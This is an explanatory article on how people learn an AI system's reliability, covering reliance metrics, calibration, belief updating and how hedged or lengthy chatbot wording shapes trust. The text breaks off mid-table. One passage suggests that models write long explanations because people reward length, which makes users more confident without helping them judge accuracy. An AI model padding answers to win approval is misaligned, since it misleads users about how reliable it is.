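# How uncertainty displays and self-monitoring features change what users expect of an AI's reliability

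## What is a mental model of AI reliability, and how is it measured?

A mental model of AI reliability is a user's expectation of which tasks or answers an AI system will get right or wrong. People build these expectations from experience, hearsay and what the system shows them about itself. That information can come from an uncertainty display, which is any number, phrase, bar or highlight that indicates how likely an output is to be wrong. It can also come from a self-monitoring feature, which assesses the system's own competence, reasoning or errors and shows the user the result.

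A user's expectation of an AI's reliability matters most when the user makes the final decision. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether a patient leaving hospital should join a follow-up programme, which is expensive but makes readmission less likely. An AI system predicts which patients will be readmitted, and 95% of its predictions are right. It predicts that this patient, an eighty-year-old woman, will stay well. The 95% figure is little help to the doctor because it is the same for every patient, and she needs to know whether this particular prediction is wrong. After a year of working with the system, she has concluded that she can trust it on elderly patients, so she accepts the prediction.

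Her conclusion is a guess at the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs an AI handles correctly and those on which it errs. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put this formally. Write x for an input, here a patient's record, and h(x) for the AI's recommendation. The error boundary is a function f that takes x and h(x) and returns T if the recommendation is correct and F if it is wrong. The mental model is a second function,

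$$m: x' \to \{T, F\},$$

which returns T for the inputs on which the user trusts the AI and F for the rest. The prime on the x is there because the user and the AI may see different things. The doctor may know that a patient skips her tablets, which the record omits, while the AI may have test results that the doctor has not read.

Where m and f differ, the user either accepts a bad recommendation or rejects a good one. Suppose the classifier always fails on young patients with low blood pressure and is right about everyone else. A doctor who has noticed only that it fails on young patients will needlessly overrule it for every young patient with normal blood pressure.

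Bansal and colleagues concede that a mental model that returns only T or F is crude. A fuller model would return a probability based on the case, the AI's output and the AI's stated confidence. An uncertainty display can help only users whose mental model takes that confidence into account.

"Mental model" often means a person's whole understanding of what a system does and how it works inside. That understanding does not guarantee an accurate sense of the system's reliability, because knowing how a language model works does not show a writer which sentence has a typo. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter with a modified version of CoAuthor, an AI writing assistant, which had spelling and grammar mistakes planted in some of its suggestions. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other also received an explanation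 of how it works. People who saw the explanation understood the system better, but they tended to accept a higher rate of flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. A pilot with eight people had pointed the other way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Trust, reliance and verification

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined "misuse" as relying on automation so much that people miss its failures, and "disuse" as neglecting automation that would have helped. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which become common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. They used "abuse" for cases where managers and designers automate a job without considering what is left for the human to do.

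In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See asked why people rely on automation too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). Their examples of misuse include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their examples of disuse include paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's view that an agent will help achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something, and they treat reliance as behaviour. Drawing on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they describe a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions if circumstances allow. A mental model of reliability belongs among the beliefs at the start of this chain.

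Circumstances such as time pressure often affect what users do, so their reliance and verification can change while their trust stays the same. Suppose the doctor rates her trust in the classifier at five out of seven. On a crowded evening, she accepts twenty recommendations without opening a chart. The next morning her rating is still five, but she has time to phone the district nurse about three of that day's twenty patients, and she overrules the classifier on one of them. Her reliance, measured by how many recommendations she accepts, has fallen from twenty out of twenty to nineteen out of twenty. Her verification, which means checking an AI's output against a source other than the AI, has risen from nothing to three phone calls. She accepted two of the nineteen recommendations on the nurse's word, which the acceptance rate does not show.

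Studies have found gaps between how much people say they trust an AI and how they rely on it. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people reported more trust but did not rely on the AI any more sensibly, and it measures behaviour for that reason. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes in its literature review that people also take advice from systems they have reservations about. Evidence that a display raises trust therefore doesn't show how it affects people's decisions.

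### The advice-taking experiment

The standard way to measure reliance is the judge-advisor system, which comes from earlier psychological research on how people take advice from other people. A participant answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. Ma and colleagues used this method with an income prediction task. Participants made a prediction and stated how sure they were, saw the AI's recommendation with or without a confidence score, and then made a final decision.

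The simplest measures record only how much people change their answers to match the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two. Switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice is how far people move a numerical estimate toward the AI's. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way, for a weight of 0.25. Neither measure reflects whether the advice was good.

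For that, researchers use two rates, and each has its own denominator. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's *wrong* answers that the user accepts. Under-reliance is the share of the AI's *right* answers that the user rejects. Here is an invented user who works through 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI that gets 80 of them right:

| What the user did | AI right (80 questions) | AI wrong (20 questions) |
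|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI from the start | 60 | 9 |
| Disagreed, then switched to the AI's answer | 12 | 3 |
| Disagreed and kept own answer | 8 | 8 |

The user accepted 12 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so her over-reliance is 60%. She rejected 8 of its 80 right answers, so her under-reliance is 10%. Dividing the 12 accepted mistakes by all 100 questions would instead put over-reliance at 12%. If the AI's accuracy then rose to 95% and she still accepted 60% of its mistakes, that figure would fall to 3%, even though she was no better at rejecting wrong answers.

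*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter count. It excludes every case in which the user's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI in those cases. The remaining cases give two rates. Relative AI-reliance is the share of cases in which a user who started out wrong switches to correct advice, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a user who started out right rejects wrong advice, here 8 of 11, or 73%. By this count, she gave in to bad advice 27% of the time that afternoon, compared with 60% by the looser count.

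The strict count isolates what the advice changed, which is what most experimenters want. But it excludes nine cases in which the user and the AI made the same mistake, and the advice may have done harm there too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A user who was unsure of her wrong answer might have reconsidered it without the AI's advice. When comparing over-reliance figures from two papers, the first thing to check is which cases each denominator includes.

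Recording the first answer also shows what the person could have done alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this to set a benchmark, the result of combining the human's and the AI's information as well as possible. The user in the table got 71 questions right alone and 80 with advice, the same as the AI alone. If she had always known whether to keep her first answer or take the AI's, she would have got 91 right.

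### Calibration and discrimination

To judge an AI's reliability, a user needs to know how often it is right and when. Calibration is the match between stated or perceived confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, of the answers someone gives a 60% chance of being right, 60% should turn out right. Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. Both concepts apply to the confidence an AI displays and to the confidence a user has in the AI.

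The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Ma and colleagues apply it to people's confidence in their own judgments. The method sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

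A score of zero is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

A user can have a perfect ECE without being able to tell which answers are more likely to be right. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ada estimates its overall accuracy correctly and gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. Her ECE is zero, but her AUROC is 0.5. Ben gives a 95% chance to 80 of the answers, of which 76 are right, and a 20% chance to the other 20, of which 4 are right. His ECE is also zero, but his AUROC is 0.875. Cleo ranks the answers as Ben does but underestimates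 their chances, giving 60% where he gives 95% and 10% where he gives 20%. Her AUROC is also 0.875, but her ECE is 0.30.

Ada, Ben and Cleo now have to decide whether to accept each answer. If they gain a point for accepting a right answer, lose a point for accepting a wrong one and score nothing for rejecting, they should accept any answer they are more than 50% confident in. Ada accepts everything and scores 60. Ben and Cleo both score 72, so Cleo's underconfidence doesn't lower her score. If the loss rises to four points, the ratio that Bansal and colleagues used in a simulated assembly-line game, they should accept only above 80% confidence. Ben still accepts the same 80 answers and scores 60. Ada's confidence is exactly 80%, so she scores zero whether she accepts everything or nothing. Cleo's confidence never reaches 80%, so she accepts nothing and scores zero. Discrimination lets users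 separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are not, and calibration lets them apply the acceptance threshold correctly, which matters more as the gain and loss become more unequal.

Lee and See had already described much of this. They called the match between trust and capability calibration, and they called how finely trust follows differences in capability resolution. They also defined specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Ada's trust has no specificity because it is the same for every function and at every moment.

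As a shortcut, some studies call reliance appropriate if people rely on the AI more when it displays high confidence. Ma and colleagues object that an AI's confidence is not the same as its correctness, and note that studies using this measure have often found better-calibrated trust without better decisions.

### What the experiment leaves out

The judge-advisor design assumes, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* states, that the person can make her own prediction and that she consults the AI before deciding. Much ordinary use meets neither assumption. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a topic may have no initial answer, and *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of conversations with ChatGPT, notes that the idea of an initial decision may then be irrelevant.

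Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may also change how they use the advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) compares this approach with showing the advice immediately, on request or after a delay. Some studies find that people decide more accurately when they answer first, perhaps because it makes them think, while others find no difference. Steyvers and Kumar also point out that many experiments use simulated advisors with a preset accuracy, whose mistakes don't overlap with human mistakes the way real systems' mistakes do. They add that the stakes are usually low and most studies last a single session, so the results reveal little about what a user believes after a year.

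The design also tends to offer only two choices, accept or reject, whereas someone at a desk could look up the answer. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Its 45 participants heard French sentences, read English translations by the speech system Whisper, and could give up points to replace any sentence with a professional translation. A language model, Mistral-7B, then answered a question from the finished passage, so that participants could not rely on general knowledge. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, minus a share for each sentence replaced, and participants lost six points if they missed an error that made the answer wrong. They therefore scored best by replacing only the sentence that mattered. The score reflects tolerance for risk as well as knowledge of the error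 boundary, since a cautious participant will replace too many sentences whatever she believes about the translations. The researchers also chose passages in which translation errors made the answer wrong 11 times out of 16, a much higher failure rate than most people would accept from a tool they use daily.

Other studies ask people directly how accurate they expect an AI to be. Han and colleagues report that Kelly and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict an AI's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and paid them for close predictions. This tests calibration for each round as a whole, but a participant could predict the accuracy well without knowing which of the 12 answers were wrong.

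Researchers have not settled on one method for measuring people's mental models of AI. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 empirical studies that tried to draw out these models. They found that the term covers two rather different projects, evaluating particular systems and collecting lay theories about AI in general. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on theory. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, free drawing and card sorting. They argue that each method assumes a different idea of what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare.

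They expect agents, systems that act on a user's behalf across files and websites, to make the problem worse. In their example, a programmer believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software should skip. She may send confidential data to an outside company without noticing. A test of which answers she would accept would not uncover her mistake, because it concerns what the agent can access.

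## How do people learn from experience when an AI is reliable?

People adjust their expectations of an AI as they see it succeed and fail. To study this learning by itself, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which players can learn only the AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Boxes of various shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line, and the player labels each one defective or not defective. An AI named Marvin recommends a label. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the correct label. The game assigns the correct labels at random, so players can't get better at spotting defects with practice. But Marvin's mistakes follow a rule. For example, it might be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else.

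Accepting a right label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and pressing the button earns nothing. Suppose Marvin is right about 80 boxes out of 100. A player who accepts every label earns

$$80 \times 4 - 20 \times 16 = 320 - 320 = 0 \text{ cents}.$$

A player who always presses the button also earns nothing. A player who knows the error boundary accepts the 80 correct labels, presses the button for the other 20 boxes and earns $3.20. Bansal and colleagues point out that players can make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

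A player with a partly correct mental model earns something in between. Suppose half of Marvin's 20 mistakes are on small red circles and half on small blue ones. A player who distrusts only the red ones accepts ten wrong labels and finishes with $1.60. Another player, who distrusts everything small, including 20 boxes that Marvin labels correctly, accepts 60 right labels and no wrong ones, and finishes with $2.40. When mistakes are this expensive, distrusting too much earns more than distrusting too little.

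Bansal and colleagues traced how one worker learned the small-circle rule. She lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles. Then she lost money several times on small blue circles, began to override Marvin on those too, and made a mistake on another small red one. After that, she worked out that colour was irrelevant and made the best choice every time. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

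### Which error boundaries can people learn?

The researchers then changed the rule that determined when Marvin made mistakes, with 25 paid online workers for each version. Players scored higher when the rule was a single combination of features, such as "red and square", than when it was two combinations, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores generally fell as the boxes gained more visible features, because players had more possible rules to consider. But adding a feature to a single combination raised scores, because "small, red and square" covers fewer boxes than "red and square", so Marvin makes fewer mistakes.

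Randomness impaired learning more, but how much depended on where it occurred. In some versions, Marvin was always right about boxes outside the rule but wrong about only 85% or 70% of the boxes inside it. Players still improved over time, but more slowly when there was more randomness. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the boxes inside the rule and 15% of those outside it, and the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half throughout.

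The payoffs help explain why. When the rule didn't apply, accepting a label now earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no mistakes in those cases. Even a player who had worked out the rule would lose 16 cents on 15 of every 100 labels she rightly accepted, and each loss would look like a reason to abandon the rule.

These results probably overstate how well people learn. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who were not trying, which may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn. Participants also found out after every box whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work. *Beyond Accuracy* dates from 2019, but *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes a shortage of research comparing different patterns of AI error, so there is little other evidence to compare with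 these findings.

### How far should one mistake change a belief?

Many systems have no error boundary as tidy as Marvin's. Users may then learn something cruder, namely how often the system is right at a given kind of task. Probability theory gives a standard for how fast they should learn it. In the Beta–Bernoulli model, each answer is simply right or wrong, and a person's belief after seeing c right answers and f wrong ones should be

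$$p(c,f) = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}.$$

Here p₀ is the belief she started with, and S is the prior weight, the number of past answers her starting belief counts as. Someone who starts at 70% with a weight of 10 reasons as if she had already seen ten answers, seven of them right. After one failure, her belief should fall to 7/11, or 63.6%. After one success, it should rise to 8/11, or 72.7%. The failure moves her further because she expected a success.

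The prior weight makes a large difference. The same failure would lower her belief only to 69.3% with a weight of 100, but to 46.7% with a weight of 2. Two people can therefore react very differently to the same mistake and both be reasoning correctly.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people with this standard. They recruited 240 American adults to work through three tasks with a simulated AI assistant: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, so these figures don't estimate what any current model can do. Each task had ten questions, for 7,200 trials in all. On each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer.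 They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

To find each person's prior weight, the researchers asked before each task what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70% and replies "about 73%" and "about 64%" has a prior weight of roughly 10. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. After a failure, the person in this example would go from 70% to about 67% instead of 63.6%. Because the prior weights came from participants' own answers, this means they moved about half as far as they had indicated they would.

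Slow learning affected what people did, because those who thought the AI more accurate were more likely to let it answer. But ten questions are too few for anyone to learn much. A perfect Bayesian might start with an estimate of 70% that counts as much as ten observations. After watching the AI get three grammar questions right and seven wrong, she would estimate (7 + 3)/20, or 50%, which is still 20 points too high.

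### Did most people learn slowly, or did many not respond at all?

An average of one half could mean that everyone updates their beliefs half as much as they should, or that people often don't update them at all. To distinguish between the two, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate*. They found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change after feedback, and 76.4% changed by less than five percentage points.

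The researchers measured responsiveness with a slope, which is 1 if reports move as far as the Bayesian formula requires and 0 if they don't respond to the evidence. The slope was 0.494 across all the reports they could compare with the formula, and 0.949 among the reports that moved.

The second figure excludes every trial on which a participant's report did not change, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention. A belief can change while the report stays the same. Suppose a participant starts at 70% with a weight of 10, and the AI fails twice. The formula lowers her estimate by 6.4 points and then by another 5.3, to 58.3%, but her actual belief falls only half as far. After the first failure she feels about three points less sure, which hardly seems worth reporting, so she leaves her answer at 70%. After the second she reports 64%. She appears to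 learn very well, because this six-point change is slightly more than the 5.3 points the formula required on that trial, but over the two trials she has moved only about half as far as she should.

Biswas and colleagues say the 0.949 describes the reports that changed and does not measure how people learn. An unchanged report could result from rounding, boredom or real stubbornness, and ten trials per task are too few to tell these apart.

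Some participants never changed their report in any of the three tasks, although on average they began and finished each task about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy. The rest began 31 points away and finished 21 points away, after seeing equally surprising feedback. Participants were more likely to change their report when the AI's latest result was further from what they expected, so they were responding to evidence at least some of the time.

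### Do recent answers count for more than old ones?

The Beta–Bernoulli formula counts successes and failures regardless of order. That makes sense if the AI's reliability is fixed, but people give extra weight to recent outcomes. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) describes three experiments in which students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. In most versions, the adviser's reliability changed without warning. After each ship, the students estimated the chance that the adviser's next classification would be right. Their estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it and never quite caught up, and the latest outcomes had a large effect on them.

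A simple alternative, the delta rule, can produce this pattern. After each answer, the new estimate is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(o - p_{\text{old}}),$$

where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the speed of learning. With α at 0.1, a failure takes a belief of 70% down to 63%, much as the Bayesian formula did. The two part company later. After 100 answers, a Bayesian who started with a weight of 10 closes less than 1% of the gap between her belief and the next result. The delta rule still closes 10% of it. A person who learns this way will notice when a system gets worse, but her estimate will never settle, because every new mistake knocks it down again.

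This also explains how people can learn slowly and still be swayed by recent events. When α is small, each answer moves the estimate only slightly, and older answers gradually lose influence.

In another model that Strickland and colleagues consider, people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then change it suddenly. That would fit the many unchanged reports in Biswas and colleagues' data. But the experiment itself may produce such jumps if leaving an answer alone takes less effort than changing it. In the ship experiments, the slider started at 50 every time, so students had to set it again whether or not they had changed their minds.

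### First impressions

Even so, early experience can have lasting effects. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants worked with automation whose reliability changed from one block of trials to the next. Its initial reliability affected how much they trusted it, but their trust did not follow the later changes, even though their performance rose and fell with the automation's reliability. This seems to conflict with the ship experiments, where students' estimates of how likely the adviser was to be right moved towards the truth. The results may differ partly because the participants in this study rated their trust instead of estimating the automation's reliability.

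People can reasonably respond more to early answers than to later ones. If a person's prior belief counts as much as 10 answers, the first answer she sees should close one eleventh of the gap between her belief and the result, and the tenth only one twentieth. In Biswas and colleagues' reanalysis, about 37% of reports changed after each of the first three answers in a task, compared with 29% to 33% after later ones, but this decline is not by itself a bias.

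Changing the order of the answers gives a clearer test. Someone who starts at 70% with a weight of 10 and sees seven right answers and three wrong ones should end at 70%, whether the mistakes came first or last. If people who saw the mistakes first end up lower, they have given too much weight to their first impression. Psychologists call this anchoring, and Nourani and colleagues (2021) reported that it affects both users' mental models of AI systems that explain their outputs and how much users rely on those systems.

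People also form expectations before they see any answers. Biswas and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they trusted automation in general. Participants' starting beliefs were about 8 points higher for each extra point on that scale.

Participants' experience with one task also affected what they expected of the AI in the next. If one participant's belief was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. For example, if one person finishes the grammar task believing that the AI is right 40% of the time and another finishes at 60%, they will start the travel task 6 to 8 points apart, although neither has seen the AI plan a trip.

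Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. Participants knew that they were using the same assistant throughout, and a system that is bad at grammar might well be bad at other things. The carry-over misled them here because the researchers had not linked the three accuracies in this way. People need to know how well one kind of success predicts another, and this varies from system to system.

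### What does one answer suggest about the next question?

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge whether a model will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. They call this judgment the "human generalization function". Their survey asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. The researchers gathered 18,972 of these before-and-after judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests.

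For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy should have almost no effect on what they expect in arithmetic. Changes in belief were regular enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict whether a given answer would change people's beliefs about a given question, with an AUROC of 0.81.

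Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's predicted probability that a belief would change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty appears to matter too. People learn little about a model's ability in chemistry when it correctly answers a basic question about colour, but they are more likely to doubt that ability if it gets the colour question wrong. This is sensible when judging people, because someone who can do hard things can usually do easy ones, but that is often untrue of language models. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed an almost identical one.

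Such gaps can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. She tries the first model, sees that it can do only arithmetic, and gives it those 100 questions, which it answers correctly. The second model does so well on hard calculus that she gives it all 300, and it gets 100 of them wrong. With the payoffs from the assembly-line game, she earns $4.00 with the first model and loses $8.00 with the second. If a mistake cost only 4 cents, she would earn $4.00 with either model.

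Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well people's beliefs about what each model could answer matched what it got right and wrong. Mistakes counted for more as the stakes rose. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best when users needed to be only 50% sure before using the model, and also when they needed to be 90% sure. At 99%, it scored worst, with 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model.

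That last difference is small and comes from a simulation. BERT predicted people's beliefs, and nobody observed which questions users would actually have given the models. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people believed the answers that turned out to be wrong. The figures imply that people would have put the chance of such an answer being right at a little over 60% for either model, and slightly higher for GPT-4. The calculus example proves that a better model can lead to worse results, but the measurements are weaker evidence that GPT-4 did so. The survey also showed people only one earlier answer, while regular users see hundreds.

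### Why are rare errors hard to learn from?

Today's models make fewer mistakes than those in Vafa and colleagues' study, so users have fewer mistakes to learn from. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and each model answered each prompt repeatedly.

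The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when the researchers required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, the average fell to 85.8%, so the models sometimes failed at tasks they could do. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong during its design, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in everyday use.

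If an AI is right 97% of the time, a user has about a 54% chance (0.97^20) of seeing no mistakes in its first 20 answers. If she initially believed it was right 90% of the time, and gave that belief the weight of 10 answers, 20 correct answers in a row should raise her estimate to 96.7%. That estimate is almost right, but she still has no idea which answers to check. On average, she will need more than 300 answers to see ten mistakes. The worker in the assembly-line game needed to see several of Marvin's mistakes to learn a two-feature rule, and Marvin made one on every small circle.

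Users also learn less from each mistake when errors are irregular. If a model miscounts the mugs once and gets them right on the next try, the user cannot tell whether it has a consistent weakness or made a one-off error. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, so a user could learn to be more careful with pictures. But as in the hardest version of the assembly-line game, mistakes occur both where the rule predicts them and where it does not, and here most of the answers about pictures are also right.

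How much this matters depends on the cost of a mistake. With Marvin's payoffs, accepting every answer from an AI that is right 97% of the time would earn $3.40 per 100 boxes, and knowing its error boundary perfectly would add only 48 cents. If each accepted mistake cost $1.60 instead of 16 cents, accepting every answer would lose 92 cents. A player who could not tell which three answers were wrong would then do better by pressing the compute button every time.

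## What does the wording of an answer lead people to believe?

Users can look for clues in the wording of an answer even if they have seen too few mistakes to know which answers to doubt. People do this with each other when they take "I'm certain" differently from "I think so". With a language model, the habit is useful only if the model sounds surer when it is more likely to be right.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence of three models with that of people who read their answers. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are no longer current.

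A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D, and the researchers read the probability of each letter. They took the model's confidence to be

$$\frac{P(\text{chosen letter})}{P(A)+P(B)+P(C)+P(D)}.$$

If the four letters have probabilities of 0.60, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, for example, the model's confidence in A is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. GPT-4o mini wrote short answers to trivia questions instead of choosing a letter. The researchers then asked it whether each answer was true or false, and calculated the probability of "true" in the same way.

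Next, the models wrote an explanation of each answer. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They never saw the models' probabilities. The researchers had picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models made more mistakes than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of these trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample.

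Steyvers and colleagues define two gaps between the model's confidence and people's. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error (ECE), and the discrimination gap is the difference in AUROC. The last column below shows people's results when the wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, default wording | People, matched wording |
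|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default wording, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. GPT-4o mini had a small calibration gap, at 0.024, but the largest discrimination gap of the three models.

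People may not realise how little they can tell about an answer's accuracy from its text. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from chatbots. Of those who had come across such answers, 58% said they had recognised them by their poor content, but they could report only the errors they had noticed.

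### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Another 179 people read the explanations, and their confidence rose with each step up in the certainty of the wording for all three models.

The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so an answer to which the model gave a 30% chance might be worded "I am sure." To estimate the effect of wording that matched the model's confidence, they reanalyzed only the judgments where the two agreed. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. In these judgments, GPT-3.5's calibration gap was 0.046, down from 0.160 with the default wording, and its discrimination gap was 0.057, down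 from 0.162. With GPT-4o mini, which had been underconfident, people were better calibrated than the model.

These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's ECE was 0.203 and their AUROC was 0.649. Both are still better than with the default wording, but the improvement is only a little over half as large.

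Another problem is that the prompts changed more than the tone. To get a hedged explanation, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was not sure, and it sometimes gave bad reasons for doubt. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but its hedged explanation suggested that they might be moving in different directions. A third experiment, with 81 people, largely deals with this objection. The models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and matching the wording to their confidence improved people's calibration and discrimination by similar amounts.

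Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which one is right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were right about as often as it was. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

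### Longer explanations

The second experiment also varied length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34 words. Other responses gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were more confident in short explanations than in these bare answers, and most confident in long explanations.

The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read superficially and treated length as a sign of quality. They also suggest that models might write long explanations because developers train them on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones.

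Detail can also persuade people of true things. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to rate claims before and after reading an AI's response. Half of the claims were factual, and the AI was always right about those, though participants did not know this. They moved further towards the AI's position when it gave more facts, statistics and sources. The AI's accuracy therefore determines whether giving more weight to detailed answers helps or harms users.

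### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Steyvers and colleagues' participants had little besides the text to judge by. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on people who could consult any source they liked. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few non-experts could answer. Most participants also saw responses from a fictional search engine, adapted from answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight responses were wrong.

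One group saw only plain answers. In a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
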